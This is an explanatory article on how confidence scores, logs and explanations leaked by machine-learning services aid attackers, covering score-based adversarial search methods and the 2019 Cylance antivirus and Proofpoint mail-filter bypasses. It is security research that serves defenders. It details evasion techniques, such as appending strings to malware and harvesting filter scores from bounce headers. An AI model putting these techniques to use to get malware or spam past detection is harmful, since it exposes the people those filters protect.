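# What logs and confidence scores reveal to attackers of machine-learning services

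## What does a machine-learning service reveal besides its answer?

A machine-learning service is a trained model that runs on its owner's computers and that other people use over a network. A customer sends in a photograph or an email, and the service sends back an answer, such as the name of an object in the photograph or a judgment that the email is spam. Large cloud companies sell these services directly. Many other products, such as mail filters and virus scanners, contain a model that customers use only through the product.

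A machine-learning service often reveals numbers from the earlier steps of its calculation along with the answer. Some services return these numbers on purpose because customers want to know how sure the model was. In other cases, engineers write them into logs or message headers while thinking only of debugging. An attacker who collects these numbers can use them to find inputs that the model gets wrong, build a copy of the model, or learn about its training data. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Anyone who runs a service has to decide how much of this information to withhold.

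### From input to label

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Take a mail filter with three of them: spam, ordinary mail and newsletter. After many layers of arithmetic the model ends up with one raw number for each class, called a logit. Logits can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to 1:

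$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Each $p_i$ is a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely a class is to be correct. The filter picks the class with the highest score as the label.

Suppose an email produces the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which sum to 11.21, and dividing each by the sum gives roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is spam. The spammer now rewords one phrase, and the logits shift a little:

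| | Logits | Spam | Ordinary | Newsletter | Label | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | spam | 0.42 |
| Reworded email | 1.9, 1.05, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | spam | 0.36 |

When a spammer rewords a message and the filter still labels it spam, a lower spam score shows that the rewording helped, so the spammer can keep it and build on it. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) describes an attack that works this way. It queries the model after each modification and keeps the change only if the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. An attacker who sees only labels gets no such guidance until the input crosses the boundary between two classes, because the label stays the same until then.

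Unrounded probabilities are also almost as useful to an attacker as the logits themselves. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits: $\ln(p_i/p_j) = z_i - z_j$. For the original email, this gives the correct difference of 1.0. The attacker can't recover a constant added to every logit, because it cancels out in the formula, but that constant doesn't affect the label.

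A score of 0.66 means a 66% chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is correct. Customers who set policy by the scores need good calibration, but attackers usually don't, because a badly calibrated score can still guide them if it falls as the input gets closer to fooling the model.

### Where the numbers turn up

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. One entry, *Discover AI Model Outputs* (technique AML.T0063), covers numbers, such as class scores, that the system doesn't need in order to work and that end users weren't meant to see. These numbers may appear in logs or in responses from an API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. Attackers may use them to identify weaknesses in the model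 and develop attacks.

MITRE added the entry in March 2025 and last revised it in May 2026. It rates the entry's maturity as "demonstrated", while some other entries are rated "realized". That rating fits the two cases listed under the entry in PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, part of a third-party copy of the catalogue. In both cases, which are filed as exercises, researchers evaded a security product in 2019, one from Cylance and the other from Proofpoint. The entry's definition covers only scores that nobody needs, so it excludes scores that customers pay for, although an attacker can use either.

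API responses are the most open channel, because any customer can read them. *Caliber* (2026) assumes an attacker who has only a standard subscription and receives a logit for every candidate output. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* treats legitimate access itself as a source of information for attackers. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI are among the providers whose language-model services return log probabilities with the text.

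A mail filter may write its score into the message headers, the technical lines that travel with an email and that mail programs usually hide. The recipient and the mail administrators can read these headers, but the sender normally cannot. This is weak protection, because a sender who gains access to a mailbox behind the same filter can send drafts to it and read the headers there. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* makes the general point that someone who uses a product that contains a model may find details of the model's inferences in logs or metadata.

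Debug logs record intermediate values so that engineers can trace a fault, and audit logs record who sent what and what the system decided. On a hosted service, the normal readers are the operator's own engineers, security staff and auditors, plus any outside firm that stores the logs for them. These records can be detailed. In the *Caliber* scenario, for example, the provider sees the account, IP address and timing of every query alongside its own scores. When the software runs on the customer's machine instead, the log is stored on the customer's disk, and whoever administers the machine can open it. That customer may be an attacker.

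An error message goes back to whoever sent the failed request. If it is carelessly written, it may reveal internal values that the ordinary response leaves out, such as a score that missed a threshold.

Explanations are the easiest output to overlook. They show which parts of the input weighed most in a decision, or which similar input would have led to a different one. A provider that hides its confidence scores may still give out a good deal of numerical detail through them. *XposedMIA* (2026) describes an attack that tries to work out whether a record was in the training data. It assumes a service that returns the label and an explanation but not confidence scores, and models its target on commercial platforms such as Amazon's SageMaker Clarify and Google's Vertex AI.

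Who can read an explanation turns out to be a complicated matter. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies that exploit explanations and found five ways in which attackers get them:

- They send a query and the service returns the explanation.
- They work one out for themselves from the service's predictions, or from a model of their own, which still works after the provider has switched explanations off.
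- They obtain a report that the service made for somebody else and that this person shared or lost.
- They have the privileged access that comes with training or debugging the model.
- They study a simplified version of the whole model that the owner has released.

Scores can be sorted the same way, and the sorting matters for defence. For example, capping the number of API requests does not stop an attacker from using a report or log that has already leaked.

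### What the attacker sees and knows

An adversarial input is one that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make the model give a wrong answer. The attacker takes an input $x$ whose true class is $c(x)$ and looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the model's label $f(x+\delta)$ differ from $c(x)$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. For example, the spammer wants the label "ordinary" and has no use for "newsletter". Most studies also cap the size of the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon$, so that a person would not notice it or would at least still see the same thing. For images, a common cap is $\epsilon = 16/255$ on the largest change to any single pixel value, or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

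To find such a change against a remote model, the attacker sends queries. A query is one input and the model's response, and the query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make before the provider detects or stops the attack, or the cost becomes too high. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023; the title the two surveys share is short for "systematization of knowledge") lists the usual constraints as rate limits, the price of queries and the wish to avoid suspicion. This kind of search can arouse suspicion because it sends long runs of near-identical inputs. The service in *XposedMIA* limits each user's queries and filters out sequences of closely related ones. Suya and colleagues also describe an attacker who has the model on their own hardware, encrypted inside a secure part of the processor. This attacker cannot read the parameters but can make unlimited queries.

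Suya and colleagues also sort services by how much each response contains, and their three grades are useful for everything that follows.

- With label-only feedback the service returns "spam" and nothing else. A face-recognition tool that reports match or no match works like this. Papers on adversarial inputs call the setting "hard-label" or "decision-based", and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) defines it strictly: the attacker gets the top label for each input and has no access to the model's architecture, parameters, gradients or output probabilities.
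- With the top few scores the service returns the leading $k$ classes and their scores. Most real prediction APIs fall here. Google's Cloud Vision, their example, draws on tens of thousands of possible labels, and few honest users would want a score for every one.
- With all scores the attacker sees the full list. This is plausible where there are only a few classes, as in the mail filter.

Some increases in the detail of a service's output reveal more than others. If the mail filter returned only its top score, the spammer would see it fall from 0.66 to 0.63 without learning which other category's score had risen. With the top two scores, the spammer can calculate the gap between them and also the third score, because all three sum to 1.

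Researchers have done the least work on the middle grade, in which the service returns only its top few scores. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 attacks and found only one designed for this kind of feedback. They beat the earlier results by adapting techniques from attacks that use all the scores, but their attack still did worse than the best label-only attacks. The top few scores include the label, so they give an attacker at least as much information as the label alone. The shortfall must therefore come from the design of existing top-few attacks, and their poor results are weak evidence that returning a few scores is safe.

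How much an attacker knows about the model is separate from how much the service returns. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, from black-box attackers, who have little or no knowledge of it and use the same interfaces as ordinary users. Gray-box attackers fall in between and might know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box attackers can run the model themselves and read every logit, so restricting the service's responses doesn't hinder them. NIST treats white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and calls black-box attacks the most practical. Countermeasures that change what a service returns target black-box attackers.

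The term "black-box" can mislead on its own, though, as Oksuz and colleagues point out. They cite work by Milli and colleagues on a service that hides its parameters but returns the input gradient with each answer. The input gradient is how fast the output changes as each part of the input changes. For a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient is $w$, so one query reveals the weights. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, ten gradient queries were enough to train a copy with 95% accuracy, while label queries took a thousand. An attacker who receives gradients is still formally black-box, like the spammer who sees only "spam", because neither can see inside the model.

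### How much the numbers help, and what it costs to withhold them

Attackers can succeed without confidence scores. NIST reports that deep neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs whether the attacker sees scores or only labels, and that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Models can also be copied without scores. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Tramèr and colleagues, who approximated models behind prediction APIs even where the API gave only the predicted class. Still, score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). That paper proposes a defence against such attacks, which is some incentive to stress the danger, but the claim agrees with the arithmetic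 of the mail filter. The importance of the saving should depend on the query budget. It may decide whether an attack succeeds if the attacker is limited to two hundred queries, but it only saves some time if access is unlimited.

Withholding confidence scores also harms honest users, who often use them to decide which cases a person should review. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that sends the web pages it is unsure about to security analysts. Researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 of these uncertain samples, so flagging them helped the defenders. The detector's operator can do this without releasing the scores, but a customer who buys only labels cannot, and cannot easily measure the model's calibration either. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* tries to restore some of what the customer loses by using yes-or-no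 comparisons of the hidden score with a threshold, at most one for each example whose true label the customer already knows.

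## How does a confidence score help an attacker find an input the model gets wrong?

Confidence scores show an attacker whether a change to the input has brought the model closer to an error, even when the label stays the same. This makes the search for an adversarial input a routine numerical problem. The attacker defines a quantity, calculated from the scores, that must fall below zero for the attack to succeed, and keeps changing the input to reduce it.

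### The gap between the top two scores

The usual choice is the gap between the model's two highest scores, as in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. Taken literally, a gap between first and second place can't go below zero, and it widens again once another class has taken the lead. Attackers avoid this by holding the true class $y$ fixed and comparing its score with the best of the rest:

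$$L(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x)$$

When the model classifies the input correctly, $L$ is the gap between the two highest scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it finds an input with $L < 0$ before using up its query budget, and as failed otherwise. An attacker who wants the model to choose a particular wrong class $t$ lowers $\max_{k \neq t} p_k(x) - p_t(x)$ instead of $L$.

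Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, replaced the scores in this formula with their logarithms and found the change essential. A well-trained network often gives nearly all its confidence to one class. For one of their photographs, the model gave 97.0% confidence to "bagel" and 0.0006% to "grand piano". If an attacker doubles the piano score, the plain gap barely changes, but the gap between the logarithms shrinks by 0.69. The gap between log scores also equals the gap between logits, the quantity that a strong white-box attack reads from inside the model.

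### A spam filter with two features

Take a simpler spam filter, with two classes and two features. Suppose $x_1$ measures how much a message reads like advertising and $x_2$ how much it resembles the recipient's usual correspondence. The filter computes a spam score

$$p = \sigma(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and labels the message spam if $p$ is above 0.5. The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, is the two-class version of softmax. With two classes the gap is $2p - 1$, so lowering the gap and lowering the spam score come to the same thing. The spammer doesn't know the formula and can only send messages and read the scores.

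| Query | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Spam score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original message | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.818 | spam |
| 2. Raise $x_1$ by 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.846 | spam |
| 3. Raise $x_2$ by 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.802 | spam |
| 4. Lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$, each by 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.426 | ordinary |

After three queries, the spammer knows how to change the message. Raising $x_1$ increased the model's confidence that the message was spam, and raising $x_2$ decreased it. The spammer therefore writes a fourth message with less of $x_1$ and more of $x_2$, and it gets through the filter. If the spammer had seen only labels, all three results would have been "spam", and the spammer would not have learned whether to raise or lower either feature.

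The calculation behind this is the finite-difference estimator. It approximates the slope of a function $f$ along feature $i$ by changing that feature alone by a small amount $h$:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

Here $e_i$ is a change of 1 in feature $i$ and 0 in all others. With $h = 0.1$, the scores in the table give slopes of 0.28 for $x_1$ and −0.16 for $x_2$, while the true slopes are 0.30 and −0.15. Together the slopes form the gradient, and the attacker moves the input in the opposite direction.

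Querying on both sides of the starting point gives a better estimate:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The score at $x_1 = 0.9$ is 0.786, so this version gives (0.846 − 0.786)/0.2 = 0.30, which is right to two decimals but requires an extra query for each feature. Using logarithms is even more accurate on this filter. The log of the ratio of the spam score to the ordinary score is 1.5, 1.7 and 1.4 for the first three queries, which gives slopes of exactly 2 and −1, the filter's weights.

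Random search skips the slopes. The attacker tries a change, keeps it if the gap shrinks and drops it otherwise:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \mu u_t & \text{if } L(x_t + \mu u_t) < L(x_t) \\ x_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $u_t$ is the direction of the trial change and $\mu$ its size. Suppose the spammer works in steps of 0.6. Raising $x_1$ sends the score up to 0.937, so that change goes in the bin. Lowering $x_1$ gives 0.574, and the spammer keeps it. Raising $x_2$ from there gives 0.426, and the label flips. Counting the original message, this too takes four queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes gradient estimation and random search as the two common approaches to score-based attacks.

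Estimating slopes and random search work about equally well on an input with two features. When the input has many thousands of values, an attacker who estimates every slope must use queries on all of them before taking a step, while one who uses random search can move as soon as a change improves the result. Random search also works when the attacker knows only whether the gap rose or fell, not by how much.

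A real email is harder to manipulate than this example suggests. The spammer changes the features indirectly, by changing words, and may not be able to change one feature without changing the other. Most of the measurements come from images, which are more convenient for research because the attacker can set every pixel directly.

### From half a million queries to a few hundred

The standard test uses classifiers that sort photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into 1,000 classes. One of these classifiers, Inception-v3, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values. The two-sided formula needs two queries per value, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

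Chen and colleagues named their attack after "zeroth order optimization" (optimisation that uses a function's values but not its gradient). At each step, their program picked 128 values, estimated the slopes for those, and changed only them. To shrink the search, the program looked for a noise pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarged it to cover the photograph. Within 1,500 steps this fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs. Each step takes 256 queries, so the attack needed at most 384,000 queries per photograph. Getting the model to label the bagel as a grand piano took 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million queries. That attack succeeded only when the program enlarged the pattern to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 along the way.

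In laboratory tests, Chen and colleagues measured slopes by changing brightness by 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a service that accepts only such files would round the change away. An attacker would have to use larger changes and accept less accurate slope estimates.

In the researchers' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack that used confidence scores produced the chosen wrong class in 96.8% of attempts. When the researchers instead made adversarial inputs on a surrogate, an attacker's own imitation of the target model, the success rate was at most 11.5%. The surrogate had only 150 images to start from, so an attacker with more images would probably have done better.

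Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies or NES, adds a faint pattern of random noise $u_i$ to the whole image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores. After $m$ patterns the estimate is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i) \right] u_i$$

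where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. If a pattern shifted the score a lot, it counts for a lot in the sum. With 25 patterns, each estimate costs 50 queries whatever the size of the image. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that $\hat{g}$ indicates, clips anything that has strayed more than 0.05 from the original, and starts again. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 such rounds. In the same experiment the median rose to 49,624 when the service returned only its top label and score, and to 2.7 million when it returned only the label.

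When a service returns only the top few scores, an attacker who wants a particular class can't track its score at first, because that class isn't on the list. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from an image of the wanted class. To make Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as a dog, they began with a photograph of a dog and gradually blended in the skiers, keeping "dog" on the returned list and raising its score again between blends. The final image looked like the skiers, with no pixel value more than 0.1 from the skiers photograph, and Cloud Vision rated it 91% dog. The attack worked even though the scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits and the length of the list varied between queries.

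In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) introduced an attack that needs fewer queries because it reuses information from earlier ones. They called it Bandits, after the "bandit" problems of decision theory, in which a player learns only the reward for the move just made. Bandits keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it at each step, whereas NES starts over each time. It also treats each block of six by six pixels as one unit. On Inception-v3, under a limit on the largest change to any value, NES failed on 22.2% of images and Bandits on 4.6%. For images on which NES also succeeded, the average number of queries fell from 1,735 to 703. But on an older classifier, VGG16, under a limit on the total change, Bandits failed on 17.2% of images and NES on 11.6%, though the researchers had not retuned Bandits for that model.

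*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes SimBA, a random search that fits into fewer than 20 lines of code. It uses only the score of the true class. At each step it picks a random direction, moves the image by 0.2 in that direction, and keeps the change if the score falls. Otherwise it tries the opposite direction. A step takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

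The directions in SimBA are at right angles to each other, and the attack never uses one twice, so no step undoes another. After $T$ steps of size $\epsilon$ the change satisfies

$$\lVert \delta_T \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$$

where the left side is the Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Four hundred steps of 0.2 therefore give a change of at most 4. The attacker can halve the step size to make the alteration less visible, and can then take four times as many steps before reaching the same total.

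A direction in SimBA can be either one colour of one pixel or a low-frequency wave, a smooth pattern of light and dark that stretches across the whole image. When the attacker would accept any wrong label, the median number of queries was 944 with single pixels and 582 with waves. Waves needed fewer queries on most images but failed on more images than single pixels did. SimBA is still in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline.

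Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in 2020, is also a random search. It alters one square patch of the image at a time and keeps the change if the gap shrinks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports that Square Attack fooled an undefended ImageNet model on 99.5% of images, compared with 87% for Bandits under the same limits.

All the figures in this table are for ImageNet, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

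| Attack | Source | Goal | Limit on the change | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Chen and colleagues | any wrong class | none fixed; average Euclidean size 1.20 | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
| NES | Ilyas and colleagues | chosen class | 0.05 per value | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| NES | Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | any wrong class | per value; size not stated with the results | 77.8% | average 1,735 |
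| Bandits | Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry | any wrong class | per value; size not stated with the results | 95.4% | average 1,117 |
| SimBA, single pixels | Guo and colleagues | chosen class | none fixed; steps of 0.2 | 100% | median 7,038 |
| SimBA, waves | Guo and colleagues | chosen class | none fixed; steps of 0.2 | about 97.5% | median 4,854 |
| Square Attack | *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* | any wrong class | 0.05 per value | 99.5% | average 134 |

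The rows are not directly comparable. Making the model output a chosen class is much harder than making it output any wrong class, and the studies limit the change to the image in different ways. The averages also cover only successful attacks, so a method that fails on difficult images appears to need fewer queries than it does. Ilyas and colleagues report that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not run ZOO under the same conditions because the two attacks measure the size of a change differently. Still, these differences are too small to fully explain the fall from hundreds of thousands of queries to hundreds.

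The cost of an attack has fallen just as steeply. Guo and colleagues gave Google's price in 2019 as $1.50 per 1,000 images. At that rate, the ZOO ceiling costs $576 per photograph, the NES median about $17, and SimBA's 582 queries 87 cents. Price alone does not stop an attacker who needs only a few adversarial images, but a provider that watches for runs of near-identical inputs may.

In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues rated random search the state of the art when the size of the change to the input has a fixed limit, but found gradient estimation better when the attacker wants the smallest possible change. Random search also works on models that have no gradient to estimate, such as those built from decision trees, whose scores change in jumps.

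### Why a few hundred queries are enough

A few hundred queries are too few to measure the slope for each of 268,203 values. The attacks succeed without most of those slopes, partly because there are so many values and partly because of how images are built.

Close to the original input, a model is roughly linear, so changing every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the gap reduces it by about $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. In the two-feature filter that sum has two terms, and the spammer had to move both features by more than 0.5. In a photograph it has 268,203 terms, so tiny changes add up to a large effect. The attacker can get many of the directions wrong and still lower the gap overall.

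Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry measured how many of the directions an attack needs to get right. They gave a one-step attack the correct direction, up or down, for a random 20% of the values in each image and chose the rest at random. Random guesses are right half the time, so about 60% of the directions were correct overall. With changes of 0.05 per value, the attack still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images.

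NES uses very rough estimates of the gradient. The cosine of the angle between an estimate and the true gradient measures how good the estimate is. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $k$ random patterns and $d$ values, the cosine is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 25 patterns and 268,203 values, that is roughly 0.01. Every NES step is therefore nearly at right angles to the best direction, and the attack succeeds by taking hundreds of steps.

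Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that NES comes very close to the least-squares estimate, which is the best available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. Any large improvement therefore has to come from knowing something about the gradient in advance, which an attacker does when the inputs are images.

Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and so do their slopes. When the researchers replaced each slope with the average over its block, the result still pointed in much the same direction as the true gradient. An attacker who treats blocks of six by six pixels as units has about 7,500 slopes to estimate instead of 268,203. By the same formula, 25 patterns then give a cosine of about 0.06, six times higher than without blocks, before allowing for the detail that the blocks lose. The gradient also changes slowly as the attack proceeds. The cosine between gradients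 at successive NES steps was about 0.9, so an estimate made at one step keeps most of its usefulness at the next.

The other image attacks rely on the same similarity between neighbouring pixels. ZOO enlarges a small noise pattern, SimBA uses smooth waves, and Square Attack changes whole patches. Guo and colleagues tested how much this helps by trying random directions on an ImageNet photograph. Either adding or subtracting the change lowered the true class's score for 98% of low-frequency waves, but for only 73% of single-pixel changes. The waves also lowered the score more steeply.

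Choosing a better fixed set of directions reduces the number of queries only up to a point. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes an attempt to improve SimBA by using the directions that gradients most often follow. These worked much better than single pixels but no better than the low-frequency waves, which seem to be about as good as any fixed set can be. To reduce queries further, the attacker needs information about the particular image. The paper gets this from surrogate models, whose gradients the attacker can compute without querying the target, and reports extremely effective attacks on other networks trained for the same task.

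### Attacks since 2020

Progress on the basic search has slowed. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, a 2026 paper, tests its defence against four attacks it calls state of the art, and three of them date from 2020 or earlier. The fourth, BruSLeAttack (2024), is designed to alter as few pixels as possible. It replaces selected pixels with values from a fixed artificial image and chooses where to try next based on the results of earlier replacements. The accept-or-reject rule has also spread beyond photographs, as the 2026 work on election systems shows.

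Newer work combines score feedback with image generators. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) searches inside a diffusion model, which produces a picture from noise in many small steps. A simplified example in the paper shows why adding a score-based attack to a generator is not enough. At each step the attacker used eight NES queries to push the picture away from its original class, and the generator then pulled it back. This fooled the target in only 10% of 100 runs. Following a surrogate's gradient worked in only 29%, because pictures that crossed the surrogate's boundary between classes often did not cross the target's. Two other methods, ATG and TSG, reached 100% and 49%. These percentages come from an illustration and don't predict success rates on real photographs, but they show that an attacker can read the scores correctly and still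 fail if the generator undoes each step.

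## How have logs and leaked scores been used against deployed products?

The clearest public examples are the 2019 attacks on Cylance's antivirus software and Proofpoint's email filter, the two cases MITRE lists under its entry on discovered model outputs. In both, researchers used scores that the product had recorded.

### The Cylance antivirus software

Cylance's software used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes how its researchers found a way to make the software accept most malicious files.

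The researchers began by turning on verbose logging, a setting that makes a program record more detail about its operation. They then gave the software a copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, with a single byte changed. The software caught it, and the log entry included a score of −852. After scanning other files, both malicious and harmless, they worked out that scores ran from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most harmless.

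Next they studied patents, public talks and the product's code, which was on their own computer. The code was obfuscated (deliberately made hard to read), but they could still follow it. They found the component that scored Windows programs and, inside one of the product's files, the encrypted model. They had expected to spend days or weeks decrypting and analysing the model. Instead, they wrote a small program that called the product's scoring function and gave it the model still encrypted. For the altered Mimikatz file, the function returned −0.852764. This matched the number in the log, apart from the scale and the extra digits, so they knew they had the right function. They could now score as many files as they liked on their own machine.

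They also traced how the product arrived at a score. It computed 7,000 features of each file and reduced them in three steps to a single number. Many features depended on the text strings in the file, such as names, messages and labels. Anyone can add text to the end of a file, whereas other features, such as the number of sections, are hard to change.

The researchers still didn't know which text to add, because the model stored only hashes, short codes computed from each string. They found a clue in a separate part of the product, a list of a few dozen families of programs. If a file closely resembled one of these, the list overrode the main model's verdict. One entry had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that the model had once misjudged the game and that Cylance had later retrained it to favour such files. They bought the game, copied about 5 megabytes of text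 from its main program, and added it to the end of the Mimikatz file. The score rose from −852 to 999. They then cut the added text to 60 kilobytes by keeping only the strings whose hashes appeared in the model.

MITRE attributes the bypass to the override list, but according to Skylight Cyber's more detailed account, the added text worked by changing the main model's score. The researchers had considered imitating a program on the list but dropped the idea because they would have had to match thousands of features.

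The log contributed little to this attack. The researchers learned from it that the product scored each file numerically, what the scale was, and what the scoring function should return for one file. They got everything else from the files on disk, including the function itself, the features, the hashes and the override list. If Cylance had kept scores out of the log, the researchers could still have found the function and checked it against the product's verdicts on a few files.

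An attacker with only the log would have had a harder time. They could have used its scores to guide a random search, but would have had no particular reason to try text from that game.

In 2021, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of their own company's antivirus models. They also relied on software installed on the customer's machine. According to MITRE, the model ran on Kaspersky's servers, but the code that computed its features ran locally, and the researchers reverse-engineered that code. They used this knowledge and the model's predictions on a collection of files to train a surrogate model. They then used the surrogate to help them alter malware, and most of the altered malware evaded the real model.

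### How well the Cylance bypass worked

Published success rates for the Cylance bypass range from 50% to nearly 90%. Two of the figures come from the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a group that handles reports of software flaws, and another comes from SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus*.

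| Source | Success rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | 88.54% | 384 malicious files, with the text added several times |
| SecurityWeek | over 83% | 384 malicious files |
| CERT Coordination Center | about 85% | a reported figure |
| Cylance, quoted by CERT Coordination Center | 50% | Cylance's internal tests |

The three higher figures probably all come from Skylight Cyber's tests. The researchers found that adding the same text more than once raised scores further, and they reached 88.54%, or 340 files, this way. The 83% figure probably comes from adding the text once. The 50% figure is harder to interpret because the warning gives no details of the files or of how Cylance applied the method. Cylance may have tested harder files or a weaker version of the attack.

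The CERT Coordination Center concluded that an attacker would need little effort to find a successful bypass at either rate. If each malicious file had an independent 50% chance of getting past the software, an attacker with three different files would have a seven in eight chance of getting at least one through. The researchers also ran some of the altered files on virtual machines protected by Cylance, and no other part of the product blocked them.

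Cylance had no warning before the findings came out, according to SecurityWeek, and at first said it was checking whether the researchers had misconfigured the product. It released a patch on 21 July 2019, three days after publication. The changes Cylance described dealt with the model and its inputs, not the log: it added checks for tampering to the code that reads files, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

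Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the published method but thought the remaining features almost certainly allowed similar ones. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber reported that the original bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the firm that the business edition was fixed, but the researchers couldn't check this.

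### The scores in Proofpoint's email headers

The leaked scores mattered much more in the Proofpoint case, because the researchers didn't have the model. Proofpoint's filter scored incoming emails and wrote the scores into their headers. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public register of software flaws, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. According to the entry, an attacker could build a copy of the model from these scores and use it to write emails that the filter would rate more favourably.

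A sender can't normally read the headers that a recipient's filter adds, but Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) describes a way to obtain them. The sender emails a nonexistent address at an organisation that uses the filter. The filter scores the email, adds the headers and passes the message to the organisation's mail server. The server can't find the recipient, so it sends back a bounce message, which may include the headers. If it does, the attacker can use each email as a query to the filter without access to any mailbox behind it.

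According to MITRE, the researchers, from the firm Silent Break Security, sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores. Of the several scores in each header, they chose one called "mlxlogscore" because it correlated with the scores for spam and phishing. It generally ranged from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer emails. They trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in an email, then searched this surrogate for words that influenced the result. "Calculation" and "asset" scored well, while "software" and "unsub" scored badly. The researchers used these findings to write malicious emails that got better scores from the real filter.

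Because this was a transfer attack, much of the searching took place on the surrogate, where Proofpoint couldn't observe it. MITRE says the emails bypassed the filter but gives no success rate.

Proofpoint played down the result, saying that the researchers had copied an interim score from its older spam engine and that the product did not use that score directly to block spam. It added that the older engine played no part in detecting viruses or other malware. The company said the vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, and that the researchers' method would not work on it.

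The argument about the newer engine is plausible, because scores for emails to a made-up address would probably be a poor guide to a model that adapts to each real recipient. The argument about the interim score is weaker, because a score that the product doesn't use directly can still influence the final decision. Its correlation with the spam and phishing scores suggests that the interim score was at least a useful guide. Proofpoint gave no test results to support either argument.

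Proofpoint rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It counted the leak of scores as a small loss of confidentiality, but it recorded no loss of integrity and so gave no weight to malicious emails that might get through because of the leak. Proofpoint also acknowledged in the rating that working attack code existed.

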